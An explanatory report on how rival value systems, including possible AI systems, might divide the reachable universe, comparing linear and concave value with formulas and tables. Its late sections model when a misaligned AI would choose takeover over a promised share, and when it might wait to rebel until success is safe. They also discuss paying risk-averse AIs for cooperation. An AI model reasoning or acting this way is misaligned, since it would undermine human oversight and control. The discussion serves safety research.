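# Dividing the Accessible Universe Among Rival Value Systems: Linear and Concave Value

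## What would be divided, and among whom?

The division of the accessible universe, a topic spanning ethics, bargaining theory and AI governance, concerns how people and AI systems with conflicting values might share the galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could physically reach. Some might want as many happy lives as those galaxies can support. Others might want the stars left alone, or want only a safe and pleasant planet. Whether they can all have most of what they want at once depends largely on how quickly extra resources stop mattering to each of them, and on the deals they can strike.

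In this report, a value system is a way of ranking possible futures and measuring how good each one is. A person, a state, a religious movement or an AI system can hold one. A faction is everyone who holds a given value system and controls some resources, and its share is the fraction of accessible resources that it controls.

### The size of the stock

The expansion of space is speeding up, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years and calls everything within it the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies (Ord calculates 17.5 billion and rounds up to reflect the uncertainty) and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

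*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay about humanity's prospects in a world that AI systems run, gives a smaller figure of about 4 billion reachable galaxies. It credits the figure to Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013), a study of how a civilisation could spread between galaxies. Ord's count is the better one for the outer limit, but only something moving at close to the speed of light could approach that limit. By Ord's rule, the number of galaxies within reach is proportional to the cube of travel speed. The probes that Armstrong and Sandberg sketch, which travel at 50, 80 and 99 per cent of light speed, would therefore reach roughly 2.5 billion, 10 billion and 19 billion galaxies. The gap between the counts matters less for a division than its size suggests, because each party receives a fraction of the total, and that fraction stays the same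 even if the total is a fifth as large. On any of these counts, the Solar System is about one star system in 10²².

The number of stars is only a rough measure of the resources available. Less than 0.1 per cent of a star's mass will ever be released as starlight, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as light, so a civilisation with better engineering would get far more energy from the same galaxy. But Ord notes that about 98 per cent of all matter is dark matter or thin plasma between the galaxies, and that both may be useless.

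All of this assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density, which it may not. Berkeley Lab's *New DESI Results Strengthen Hints That Dark Energy May Evolve* (2025) reports signs of change over the past 11 billion years in the largest three-dimensional map of the universe, and UKRI's *DESI completes 3D map of the Universe and continues exploring* still describes the early results as hints. Modest departures from a constant density would leave the stock finite and the analysis much the same. If the acceleration stopped altogether, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies a civilisation could reach, and the idea of a share of the whole would need rethinking.

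### Why AI makes the question practical

There is little physical reason to hurry the division. Each year of waiting puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the total, and Ord calculates that a delay of 50 million years would lose only 1 per cent. A civilisation that debated the division for a century would gain overall if it used its galaxies even slightly better as a result.

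Any reason to hurry comes from rivals. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that settling the reachable universe is a fairly small job for a civilisation that has automated its industry. They model a machine of about 30 grams that lands on an asteroid, builds copies of itself from local material and sends them onward. Launching enough of these to start settling every reachable galaxy would take about six hours of the Sun's energy output. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) adds that, if the technology is possible, a single actor could start a wave of settlement that takes every galaxy in its path.

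Armstrong and Sandberg thought humans might plausibly have self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence within the next few millennia. Superintelligent AI, far more capable than any human, would shorten that timescale. In *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill think an AI-driven industrial explosion could bring widespread space settlement within years or decades. They add that the first wave of probes might capture nearly everything that will ever be available.

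The first division may be permanent. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives two reasons. AI systems can copy themselves exactly and check later versions against stored originals, so they could enforce a constitution or a treaty indefinitely. And a faction that holds a star system could probably defend it against a much richer attacker, because of the distances, the difficulty of aiming across light years, and the defender's option of threatening to destroy what the attacker came for. The second reason is conjecture, since nobody has fought such a war, and if it is wrong, another division might follow. In about 150 billion years, though, the expansion of the universe will have cut every group of galaxies off from every other, and no faction could then take territory in another group.

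### The claimants

An equal split among everyone alive is the easiest scheme to picture. With some 8 billion people and 20 billion galaxies, each person would get two and a half galaxies, or more than a trillion stars. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that many of the galaxies would then go to people who have no use for them, or who would waste them or do harm with them. If whoever arrives first keeps what they find, a tiny number of people or organisations could end up with nearly everything. States are also obvious claimants. Forethought imagines territories going to different groups in rough proportion to their power at the time of settlement.

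Moral and religious movements would also have claims. Some environmentalists, and some people who put preventing suffering first, would consider any widespread settlement a catastrophe and want most of the cosmos kept as a permanent nature reserve. People who think a planet of flourishing lives is better than a barren one would see that as a terrible loss.

AI systems with aims of their own are also possible rivals. They would be here from the start, unlike the alien civilisations people used to worry about, which are at astronomical distances. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats it as likely that such systems keep nearly the whole stock and leave humanity a tiny share, though people could live very well on it. AI systems might also acquire a share lawfully. If digital beings receive full political rights and multiply faster than humans, they could soon hold most of the votes.

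One person can belong to more than one faction. Someone may spend part of a fortune on comfort and another part on a cause, and for the purposes of a division, those two parts count as if they had different owners.

### Satisfaction and goodness

It is easy to confuse how well a division satisfies each faction by its own standards with how good the whole future is according to the correct moral view, if there is one. The first is measured by a faction's value fraction, which is the value the faction gets, on its own ranking, divided by what it would get from controlling everything.

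A faction's own valuation of its territory can differ completely from what the territory is worth on the correct view. Suppose one faction covers its galaxies with temples to a god who does not exist, and is very pleased with the result. Its value fraction is high, but on the correct view those galaxies may be worth almost nothing. A future in which every faction is content could therefore be a poor one. Forethought makes the related point that, if some groups use their territory in the best possible way and others do not, the value of the future could lie anywhere between nothing and the maximum, depending on how much the first groups control.

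Readers who doubt that there are moral facts can still ask the second question in a different form. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that they replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. They would then ask how good the whole division is according to those preferences.

### Measuring value by gambles

Saying that a faction gets half of what it could have had requires a definition of "half" for the value of a future. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future a eutopia if it has at least 90 per cent of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve, and mostly great if it has at least 50 per cent. They define these proportions by comparing gambles, so a eutopia is more than twice as good as another future exactly when a coin toss between the eutopia and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of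 that other future.

The general method sets the value of extinction at 0 and that of the best feasible future at 1. The value of any future F is the probability p at which F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. This works for any ranking of gambles that satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility theory, one of which is that every pair of prospects can be compared. Some moral views violate these axioms. The method also doesn't determine what anyone may do, since a person can think a gamble better than a sure thing and still think it wrong to take that risk on behalf of everybody else.

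Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any one time, all within the Solar System, on Earth or elsewhere as they prefer. They are very happy, and free to do nearly anything that harms no one. Many cultures coexist, science advances safely, negotiation has replaced war, and Earth's wild places have recovered. Animals and digital minds hardly suffer.

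In one illustration, common-sense utopia scores 0.8 for someone whose value levels off early, so that person should risk extinction for the best feasible future only if the chance of achieving it is above 80 per cent. For someone who thinks a billion such civilisations are a billion times as good as one, the score is tiny. That person should prefer a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

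Each value system has its own zero and unit, so these scores cannot be meaningfully added across factions. Even if two factions each score 0.5, they may not have had the same amount at stake.

### Linear, concave, bounded and satiable value

Let r be the resources that a faction spends well by its own standards, and let V(r) be the value it gets from them, with V(0) = 0. Let R be the total accessible resources. We can then define the four terms as follows.

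| Kind of value | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | V(r) = kr, with k a positive constant | Twice the resources, twice the value |
| Concave | V(r + 1) − V(r) gets smaller as r grows | Each further unit adds less than the last |
| Bounded | V(r) ≤ B for every r, however large | There is a ceiling, B |
| Satiable | V(0.01R) ≥ 0.9 × V(R) | A small share, here 1 per cent, brings nearly all the value |

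The standard example of linear value is total utilitarianism, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. At cosmic scales one region of space is much like another, so twice the space supports about twice the wellbeing. Under linear value, each parcel of resources also contributes independently of what happens in the others. Forethought's example of a bounded value system is a variant in which value always rises with total wellbeing but never exceeds a fixed limit.

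Concave value need not be bounded. If V(r) = √r, a faction needs four times the resources to double its value, but it can keep doubling for as long as the resources last. A value system can also be satiable without having a ceiling. If V(r) = log(1 + r), with r counted in star systems, value has no upper limit, yet the first 1 per cent of 10²² systems brings about 91 per cent of the value of having them all, compared with 10 per cent under the square root. Conversely, a bounded value system may have a ceiling so far above anything 10²² stars can supply that its curve is practically straight over the attainable range. A negotiation over galaxies therefore depends on the shape of the curve between zero and R.

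Because gambles define the quantities of value, the shape of a faction's value curve also determines how it ranks gambles over resources. A faction with concave value prefers half the stock for certain to a coin toss for all or nothing, while a faction with linear value is indifferent between them.

### Easygoing and fussy views

Factions differ in how particular they are, as well as in how much they need. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view easygoing if a wide range of likely futures would count as nearly the best by its standards, and fussy if only a narrow range would. To test a view, they assume that humanity survives and that no one tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome as such. The view is fussy if, under those assumptions, a future that is mostly great by its standards is very unlikely, say below 1 per cent.

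A view can be fussy about scale. On a linear view, for example, a flourishing Milky Way with nothing beyond it would achieve only about one 20-billionth of what was possible. A view can also be fussy about how matter is used. If one arrangement yields far more value per star than nearly any other, then galaxies arranged in almost any other way are mostly waste. Or a view can require many things to go right together. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a toy model in which the value of a future is the product of five independent factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the product averages only about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores just 0.034, compared with 0.48 at the 99.9th. The model shows how a future could do fairly well on most factors and still lose most of its value. The factors are arbitrary, though, and real ones would probably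 be correlated, which would soften the result.

Whether a view is easygoing or fussy matters as much for a division as the shape of its value curve. Someone with an easygoing view may value much of what other factions do with their galaxies. Someone with a fussy view will usually get almost no value from those galaxies, and so has a reason to offer their owners something in exchange for using them differently. A moral trade is an exchange that each party accepts because it makes the world better by that party's own moral view. For example, a faction that loves wilderness might give some of its stars to one that wants more flourishing lives, in return for a promise that no animal will suffer anywhere in that faction's territory.

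## How much of what it wants does each value system get from its share?

Before anyone trades, a faction has only its own share to work with. If it controls a share s of the total stock R, and V is its value curve, its value fraction is

f(s) = V(sR) / V(R).

The formula assumes that the faction uses its whole share well by its own standards and that nothing in anyone else's territory matters to it.

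### Four curves

For a linear faction the constant in V cancels, so f(s) = s. For square-root value the stock cancels too, and f(s) = √s.

For logarithmic value, V(r) = log(1 + r), f(s) depends on the total stock R as well as the share s. If R is 10²² star systems and r is measured in star systems, f(s) is very nearly (22 + log₁₀ s) / 22. Each time a faction's share shrinks tenfold, it loses 1/22 of the value it would get from the whole stock, or about 4.5 percentage points.

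The fourth curve, V(r) = 1 − e^(−r/k), has a ceiling. Here k is a quantity of resources that sets how soon the curve flattens. A faction with k star systems has 63 per cent of the most it could get. With 2k it has 86 per cent, and with 5k more than 99 per cent. The example uses k = 10¹¹, about a fifth of the stars in an average galaxy if 20 billion galaxies hold 10²² stars.

The table gives the value fraction of each faction when equal factions split the stock.

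| Number of factions | Linear | Square root | Logarithm, unit one star system | Logarithm, unit one galaxy | Saturating, k = 10¹¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 70.7% | 98.6% | 97.1% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 31.6% | 95.5% | 90.3% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 90.9% | 80.6% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 72.7% | 41.8% | nearly 100% |

Uncertainty about the number of stars hardly affects these figures. Across Ord's range of 10²¹ to 10²³, a logarithmic faction with a hundredth share gets between 90.5 and 91.3 per cent of what it wants, and the linear and square-root figures don't change.

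An equal split among all 8 billion people would make each share much smaller. Someone with the saturating curve would still get 99.9996 per cent of the value possible, someone with the logarithmic curve 55 per cent, and someone with the square-root curve about 0.001 per cent.

### The saturation scale

Three of these curves are concave, yet a 1 per cent share gives a faction anywhere from 10 per cent to nearly all of what it wants, depending on the curve. We can therefore infer little from concavity alone about whether a faction will be content with a small share. That depends on how large the share is compared with the scale at which the faction's value levels off.

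With square-root value, returns diminish at the same rate whether the faction starts with one star or a billion galaxies. The same is true of any curve of the form V(r) = rᵃ, where a share s of the resources gives a fraction f(s) = sᵃ of the value, however big the stock is. To get 90 per cent of the value from 1 per cent of the resources, a faction with such a curve would need an exponent below about 0.023, roughly a forty-fourth root.

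The saturating curve has a ceiling whatever its scale, k, but the value of a small share depends on k. A faction needs about 2.3k to reach 90 per cent of the ceiling and 4.6k to reach 99 per cent. If k is 10¹¹, a hundredth of the stock is a billion times k, so it brings the faction almost all the value it would get from the whole stock. The same share brings 63 per cent of that value if k is 10²⁰, 9.5 per cent if k is 10²¹, 1.6 per cent if k is 10²², and 1.0 per cent if k is 10²⁴, the same as with linear value.

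For the logarithm, the unit u plays the role of k. Changing it changes the shape of the curve, V(r) = log(1 + r/u), because of the 1 inside the bracket. The curve is almost straight while r is well below u, and once r is well above u, each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Moving the unit from a star system to a galaxy cuts the stock from 10²² units to 2 × 10¹⁰. A hundredth share then brings the faction 81 per cent of what it wants rather than 91, which is no longer enough to call it satiable. If u were the whole stock, a hundredth share would bring 1.4 per cent. Calling someone's values logarithmic is therefore uninformative until we know whether the first star system or the first galaxy makes the big difference to them.

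All these figures also depend on setting the value of having nothing at zero, as though the rest of the universe were empty. Forethought points out that someone whose value levels off with the total amount of good in the whole universe may behave almost exactly like someone with linear value. If alien civilisations have already created a great deal of good, anything we do adds little to the total, and the curve relating value to total good is nearly straight over such a small change.

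To put numbers on this, let B be the resources already doing good elsewhere. The value fraction becomes

[V(B + sR) − V(B)] / [V(B + R) − V(B)].

If B is only as large as R, a 1 per cent share gives a square-root faction 1.2 per cent of what it wants instead of 10 per cent, and a logarithmic faction 1.4 per cent instead of 91 per cent.

The argument doesn't work for every concave curve. With V(r) = 1 − e^(−r/k), a large B shrinks every gain the faction can still make by the same factor, which cancels when those gains are compared. A 1% share still brings nearly all of the remaining value. The hyperbolic tangent, Forethought's own example of a bounded curve, behaves the same way far from zero. These curves are nearly straight over an addition only if the addition is small compared with k, and one that is small compared with B can still be enormous compared with k.

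### Adding up the fractions

Suppose n factions with the same kind of curve split the stock equally and we add up their value fractions. For linear value the total is 1, however unequal the split, because each faction's value fraction equals its share. For square-root value the total is n × √(1/n), or √n, so 100 factions have a total of 10 and a million have 1,000. An unequal split lowers the square-root total. Two factions with half each have a total of 1.41, while a split of 99 to 1 gives only 1.09.

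For satiable value, the total is nearly n, so a hundred factions with the saturating curve get almost 100 between them. However many factions there are, the total can't exceed R/k, or 10¹¹, because the stock contains only that many portions of size k.

These totals do not measure how good a division is, because each value system has its own unit. Adding across value systems assumes that the gap between nothing and the best possible outcome is equally important on every view. Forethought lists this as one of several ways to put rival moral views on a common scale. Others equate the gap between the worst and best outcomes, the variance of value across outcomes, or the importance of some everyday event such as stubbing a toe. Philosophers disagree about which is right and whether such comparisons mean anything.

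The total also depends on how we count factions. If a satiable faction splits into equal halves over a minor disagreement and each takes half the territory, the total rises by nearly 1, even though almost all the territory is used as before. A faction with monstrous goals also adds as much to the total as any other.

### What one more per cent is worth

The table shows how many percentage points of value a faction gains from one extra percentage point of the stock, depending on how much it already has. For the logarithm, the stock is measured in star systems.

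| Change in share | Linear | Square root | Logarithm | Saturating, k = 10¹¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 1% | 1 | 10 | 90.9 | nearly 100 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 4.1 | 1.4 | almost 0 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 0.7 | 0.04 | almost 0 |
| 99% to 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | almost 0 |

A linear faction values its last 200 million galaxies as much as its first 200 million. A saturating faction with 1 per cent of the stock could give up all but a hundred-millionth of its territory and still keep 99.995 per cent of its value.

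The slope of √s is 1/(2√s), which is greater than 1 when the share s is below a quarter. Below that point, a little extra territory adds more to a square-root faction's value fraction than to a linear faction's. The same is true of the logarithmic faction below about 2 per cent. A faction with concave values and very little territory may therefore have more reason than a linear faction to press for a slightly larger share, if each measures the gain on its own scale.

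### Division and the middling future

These slopes bear on an older argument about how to improve the long-term future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, Maxipok, that anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The rule makes most sense if nearly all possible futures are either extremely good or close to worthless, and nothing we do could produce one in between. Forethought calls this assumption Dichotomy and gives two general arguments against it, one of which is that resources could be divided.

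One defence of Dichotomy is that the best use of resources is vastly better than almost any other likely use. If it is a thousand times better, a future controlled by a single group is worth 1 if that group pursues the best use and 0.001 if it doesn't. But if those who pursue the best use hold a share s of the resources, and everyone else achieves a thousandth as much per star, the future is worth s + (1 − s)/1000, which is just over 0.3 when s is 30 per cent.

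Another defence is that any reasonably good society will drift towards the ideal over time. Division weakens this defence in the same way, since some territories may drift towards the ideal while others never do. Forethought adds that individuals may divide their own budgets, spending part on themselves, part on what is really good, and part on what they wrongly believe to be good.

In a simple model, each group has a one in ten chance of using its territory in the best way, and all other uses are worth nothing. If one group controls everything, the future has a 10 per cent chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0. If 100 groups with independent values hold equal shares, the expected value is still 0.1, but the result lies between 0.04 and 0.16 about 95 per cent of the time. Most futures are then middling, and the chance of a mostly-great future falls from one in ten to almost zero.

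This result depends largely on the groups being independent. If all 100 took their values from the same AI advisers, they might all get things right or all get them wrong, and the two extremes would return. Forethought's argument therefore depends on lasting differences between groups as well as borders.

The argument is also weaker if value is bounded. If using a small territory well is enough to get close to the maximum value, most divided futures are close to the best possible, provided that nobody else is producing things that are bad on the same view. Forethought doubts that this condition would hold.

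Where value is linear, however, a small change in share can matter more than an equal change in the chance of survival. Suppose civilisation has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and a linear faction expects 10 per cent of the stock if it does. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.001 (0.01 × 0.1) to the faction's expected value fraction. Raising its share by one point adds 0.008 (0.8 × 0.01), eight times as much. For a logarithmic faction in the same position, the extra point of survival is worth about six times as much as the extra point of share. These comparisons do not take into account how easy each change is to bring about.

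Forethought illustrates the conflict with a world government that would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction but make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all later times. Under Maxipok, the government is the better choice, although it lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95. If removing the risk instead required a faction to give up 5 per cent of its territory, a linear faction should refuse, and so should a square-root faction, which would lose about 2.5 per cent of its value. A logarithmic faction with a hundredth of the stock should accept, because it would lose only about 0.1 per cent.

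### When variety counts

So far, value has depended only on the quantity of resources well spent. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft in population ethics, proposes that value also depends on what already exists. The draft starts from a problem for total utilitarianism. With digital minds, getting the most wellbeing from a fixed stock of resources would probably mean finding the most efficient kind of life and making as many copies of it as possible. Many people feel that such a future would be impoverished, even if every copy were blissful.

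On the saturation view, all possible kinds of experience form a landscape, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its own spot and the area around it. The first few experiences of a kind make its spot much brighter, and later ones add less and less, up to a maximum brightness. The value of a world is the total brightness from good experiences minus a corresponding total for bad ones. Value is therefore concave and bounded within each kind of experience, but it adds up across kinds that are different enough.

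In the draft's toy model, the landscape is a grid of nine cells, each with a maximum brightness of 1. Endless copies of one kind of experience can light at most six cells, so their value never exceeds 6, while a varied world can approach 9. The draft doesn't apply the model to rival factions, but it's easy to extend. If two factions fill their territories with the same kind of life, the total stays below 6. If one copies the kind in the middle of the top row and the other copies the kind in the middle of the bottom row, together they light all nine cells and the total can approach 9, even if neither faction cares about variety.

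In the full theory, a division that reflected only a few disagreements would achieve far less. Forethought suggests that a near-perfect world would need trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, each adding only a tiny part of the possible value. If 8 billion people each filled a territory with copies of one favourite life, they would supply less than a hundred-trillionth of that variety. A pluralistic division would do well on this view only if the territories themselves also contained enormous variety.

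People who hold the view would not necessarily settle for a small share either. The draft favours a version in which value is nearly linear until very similar experiences become extremely common. In one of its illustrations, a kind of experience needs trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get past half its maximum brightness. With trillions of trillions of kinds, that takes roughly 10⁶⁰ experiences, ignoring overlap between neighbouring kinds. A hundred billion people around each of 10²² stars for 5 billion years would have only about 10⁵⁰ one-second experiences. Digital minds might have far more, and the draft's numbers are only illustrative. But with these numbers, a faction that spread its resources across many kinds of life would have almost linear value over the whole attainable range.

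Such a faction could not calculate its value fraction from its own share alone. If its neighbours had already created many lives of the kinds it planned, its own stars would add less value, and it would do better to create kinds of lives they had not. The values of two populations can be added together only when the kinds of lives they cover do not overlap.

The view conflicts with two principles about wellbeing, which is a serious drawback. Suppose everyone in a varied world were raised to the level of its happiest member. Under the Pareto principle, a change that benefits some people and harms nobody is an improvement, so the new world is better. The new world also has the same distribution of wellbeing as a world of identical copies of that happiest person, so anyone who cares only about how many people there are at each level must rank the two equally. Together, these principles imply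 that the world of copies is better than the original varied one. Forethought applies both principles only when comparing worlds with the same kinds of experience, and so accepts that a world can get worse overall even though everyone in it is better off.

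## When is a guaranteed share better than a fight for everything?

A faction might prefer to gamble on winning everything rather than settle for a share. Suppose it would win a contest for the whole stock with probability p, the fighting would waste a fraction c of the stock, and the loser would get nothing. The winner would then hold 1 − c of the stock, so on average the contest is worth p × f(1 − c) to the faction. We can multiply value by probability in this way because gambles define the quantities of value in the first place. A guaranteed share s is better than the contest when

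f(s) > p × f(1 − c).

This means s > p(1 − c) for linear value and s > p²(1 − c) for square-root value. A faction with logarithmic value needs about (R(1 − c))ᵖ star systems, where R is the total number. The table gives the smallest acceptable share of 10²² star systems when fighting wastes nothing.

| Chance of winning | Linear | Square root | Logarithm, unit one star system | Saturating, k = 10¹¹ |
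|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | about 160 star systems | 0.02 of a galaxy |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 10¹¹ star systems | 0.14 of a galaxy |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 0.6% of the stock | 0.46 of a galaxy |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 60% of the stock | 0.92 of a galaxy |

With an even chance of winning, the logarithmic faction should accept one part in 10¹¹ of the stock, about a fifth of an average galaxy. With a 90 per cent chance it needs more than 100 million galaxies, and with a 99 per cent chance it needs most of the universe, because it always gains some value from having more. Even at 99 per cent, the saturating faction needs less than one galaxy.

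### Room for a deal

Two factions can both accept a division only if their minimum shares add up to less than the whole. Suppose two linear factions agree that the first would win a fight with probability p, and that fighting would waste a fraction c of the stock. Their minimum shares are p(1 − c) and (1 − p)(1 − c), which add up to 1 − c, so all they can gain from peace is the fraction c that fighting would waste. If fighting wastes nothing, they have no reason to prefer either option. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives the example of an agent that wants only paperclips and has twice the power of one that wants only staples. Both are indifferent between a guaranteed split of two-thirds to one-third and a contest for everything at the same odds.

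If two square-root factions have even odds of winning, each needs only a guaranteed quarter of the stock to match the expected value of fighting, which leaves half to divide by bargaining. Much of the stock is left to bargain over even if only one faction is concave. When a linear faction faces a logarithmic one at even odds, the linear faction needs half and the logarithmic one needs almost nothing. Tomasik compares this to insurance, which people buy because they dislike risk, from companies that are nearly indifferent to it.

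Concave value also makes peace less vulnerable to overconfidence. Suppose two linear factions each think they have a 60 per cent chance of winning. At least one is overconfident, and together they demand 120 per cent of whatever would survive the fighting, so no division satisfies both unless fighting would waste more than a sixth of the stock. Even with no waste, square-root factions can find a division until each puts its chances above 71 per cent, and logarithmic factions can do so until each puts its chances above 98.6 per cent. Tomasik suggests that such conflicting estimates may be one reason animals and states fight over things they could have divided according to strength.

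Some factions might have increasing returns. Tomasik imagines an agent that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size, so that half the matter in the universe is worth only a quarter as much as all of it. At even odds, this agent would accept a guaranteed share instead of fighting only if the share were at least 71 per cent of the matter. Two such agents could agree on a division only if fighting would waste more than 29 per cent of the matter. They could still avoid the waste by holding a lottery for everything, provided the loser would accept the result. Tomasik thinks agents like this are rare.

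### Compromise without diminishing returns

Tomasik's main example is a contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce wild animal suffering even if that means removing most habitats. The side that first controls an artificial general intelligence decides the matter for the whole accessible universe. Each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

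They could do better by agreeing on which animals to keep. The ecologists may care more about species diversity and large, majestic animals than about vast numbers of termites. The welfarists could remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, choosing the ones the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every species. Lifelike robots or simulated animals that don't suffer might replace some of the rest. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this compromise at 60 and get it for certain.

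The gain doesn't require either side to have diminishing returns to resources. Suppose each side simply adds up its points. The ecologists put 60 of their 100 points on keeping large animals and 40 on keeping insects, while the welfarists put 40 on ending the suffering of large animals and 60 on ending that of insects. Keeping the large animals and removing the insects gives each side 60 points. If both sides had the same priorities, every division would give them 100 points in total, and a guaranteed compromise would be no better on average than the race.

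Tomasik describes both sides as having diminishing returns to control, since each would use its first bit of influence on what it cares about most. But that requires different things to control. If two linear factions want incompatible things from 20 billion similar galaxies, neither wants any particular galaxy more than its rival does. Two square-root factions would still gain from a division, because half the galaxies for certain would give each 71 per cent of the value it places on having them all, against an expected 50 per cent from a fight.

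### Does a bigger pie make people less greedy?

Growth in total resources might also make a fight less attractive. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that the prospect of a thousandfold growth in resources would weaken the incentive to take 90 per cent rather than 50. He assumes that value is roughly logarithmic in resources, and compares the possible outcomes with what the parties have before the growth.

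If two sides each start with half a unit of resources and the total grows from 1 to 1,000 units, an equal division takes each side from 0.5 to 500 units. This raises the natural logarithm of each side's resources by 6.9. Taking 90 per cent of the total would raise a side's logarithm by 7.5, only 8.5 per cent more.

If value is logarithmic, increasing a share from 50 to 90 per cent adds the logarithm of 1.8, about 0.59, however large the total is. Expansion therefore doesn't make the extra 40 per cent any less valuable. Drexler addresses this problem in a footnote, saying that most people would care much more about doubling their present income than about doubling an enormous windfall, although a logarithm values the two equally. The argument depends on either that psychological claim or some risk that grabbing more will lose the gains from expansion.

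Suppose a side that tries to take 90 per cent and fails keeps only what it started with. The table shows how likely success must be for the attempt to be better than accepting half.

| Growth in total resources | Logarithmic value | Linear value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 41% | 29% |
| 1,000 times | 92% | 56% |
| 10²² times | 99% | 56% |

For a logarithmic side, growth on this scale makes almost any gamble bad. For a linear side, the chance of winning needed to justify a fight never rises above five in nine, however much the total grows, and the disputed 40 per cent gains value in proportion. Drexler's argument is therefore a good reason to expect peace among people with ordinary material wants, but a weak one where somebody wants as much of something as possible.

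The answer also depends on when the parties decide. Drexler stresses that they must in effect face a single choice about a huge expansion. If they expand first and argue later, each already has 500 units, and a side that could safely fall back on those 500 would have little to lose by trying for 900. Drexler adds that the value some people place on power over others would remain a problem, though defences could be good enough to keep one party's wealth from threatening another's security.

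### An AI system's choice

AI systems could face the same choice. Suppose one has aims its developers did not intend and some chance of taking control. It can cooperate with humans and receive a share, or it can rebel. It also has to consider whether they will keep their promise. If it thinks they will do so with probability q, and expects nothing if they break it, cooperation is better when

q × f(s) > p × f(1 − c).

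Since f(s) can't exceed 1, no promise is large enough if q is smaller than p and rebellion wastes nothing.

This treats the universe outside the AI system's share as worthless to it, which may be wrong. Value fragility is the hypothesis that if two value systems differ even slightly, a future optimised very hard for one will be worth little by the other. People usually raise it as a worry about what an AI system would do after taking over, but it also applies to how an AI system would value a future run by humans. A system with a slightly distorted idea of helpfulness might think that humans with superintelligent assistants were wasting nearly every galaxy, and so have much more to gain from control than if it valued what they were doing.

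Value fragility adds most to the danger from systems that might succeed in taking over but could easily fail. Suppose a human-run universe would give a system 99 per cent of the value it would get from control, and a failed takeover would give it nothing. The system should reject a 90 per cent chance of taking over. If the human-run universe were worth only 5 per cent as much as control, a 10 per cent chance would be enough. But a system with a 99.9 per cent chance of success has a reason to take control in both cases, unless it objects to taking control or to the means.

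A human-run universe might look better to an AI system with linear values than value fragility implies. Some of the system's motives might concern its present task or its own conduct rather than the use of distant galaxies. Humans might also give some weight to its aims or deliberately reserve resources for it. A takeover might require many AI systems with different aims, which would then have to divide what they won. If a hundred linear systems would divide the universe equally after a rebellion with a 50% chance of success, each should accept any guaranteed share above 0.5%. Satisfying all of them would still take about half the universe.

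### Paying AI systems that dislike risk

A modest share of resources can satisfy an AI system with satiable values, whereas an insatiable system can always gain by taking more. A deal with a satiable system therefore requires giving up far less. *Risk-Averse AIs* credits Carl Shulman in 2010 and Nick Bostrom in 2014 with early discussions of what it calls resource-satiable preferences.

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to be risk-averse as a failsafe. Developers would still try to give a system good aims, but if they failed, it might at least prefer a likely payment to a less likely conquest. Thornley and MacAskill suggest that risk aversion may also largely explain why so few people attempt world conquest.

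They recommend the saturating curve from the previous section, with wealth measured in dollars. In their main example, k is $100. An AI system thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success, and that humans have a 51 per cent chance of keeping a promise to pay. It will cooperate for about $394, because

0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)) > 0.5.

Spread over time, that is about 10 cents a day if the system discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year. A linear system that fully trusted the offer would need more than half the universe to accept it. If it trusted the offer only 51 per cent, it would need 98 per cent of the universe.

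The curve doesn't have to be this extreme. If k is $1 million, the system is almost risk-neutral about gambles of about $1,000, yet $3.94 million is still enough to buy its cooperation. But if k were very small, the system might prefer a near-certain theft of $10 to working for a larger payment it was less sure of receiving.

Thornley and MacAskill accept that the scheme has a limit. A sufficiently powerful system could be more confident of winning a rebellion than of being paid, and would then rebel however much it was offered. They hope to make deals with earlier, weaker systems, paying them to reveal their real aims and to help with the research needed to align later systems.

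Some readers think this would only postpone the danger. One commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that cautious systems might accept deals, or do nothing, until they could take over safely. Bolder systems might try early and fail, which would give people striking evidence of the problem. Thornley replies that bold systems would try only if they had a real chance of success, so humanity would have to risk a successful takeover to get that evidence. A cautious system could provide evidence by spending its payment on its real aims. The commenter still thinks a failed takeover would persuade far more people, but on balance would prefer risk-averse systems if developers could choose.

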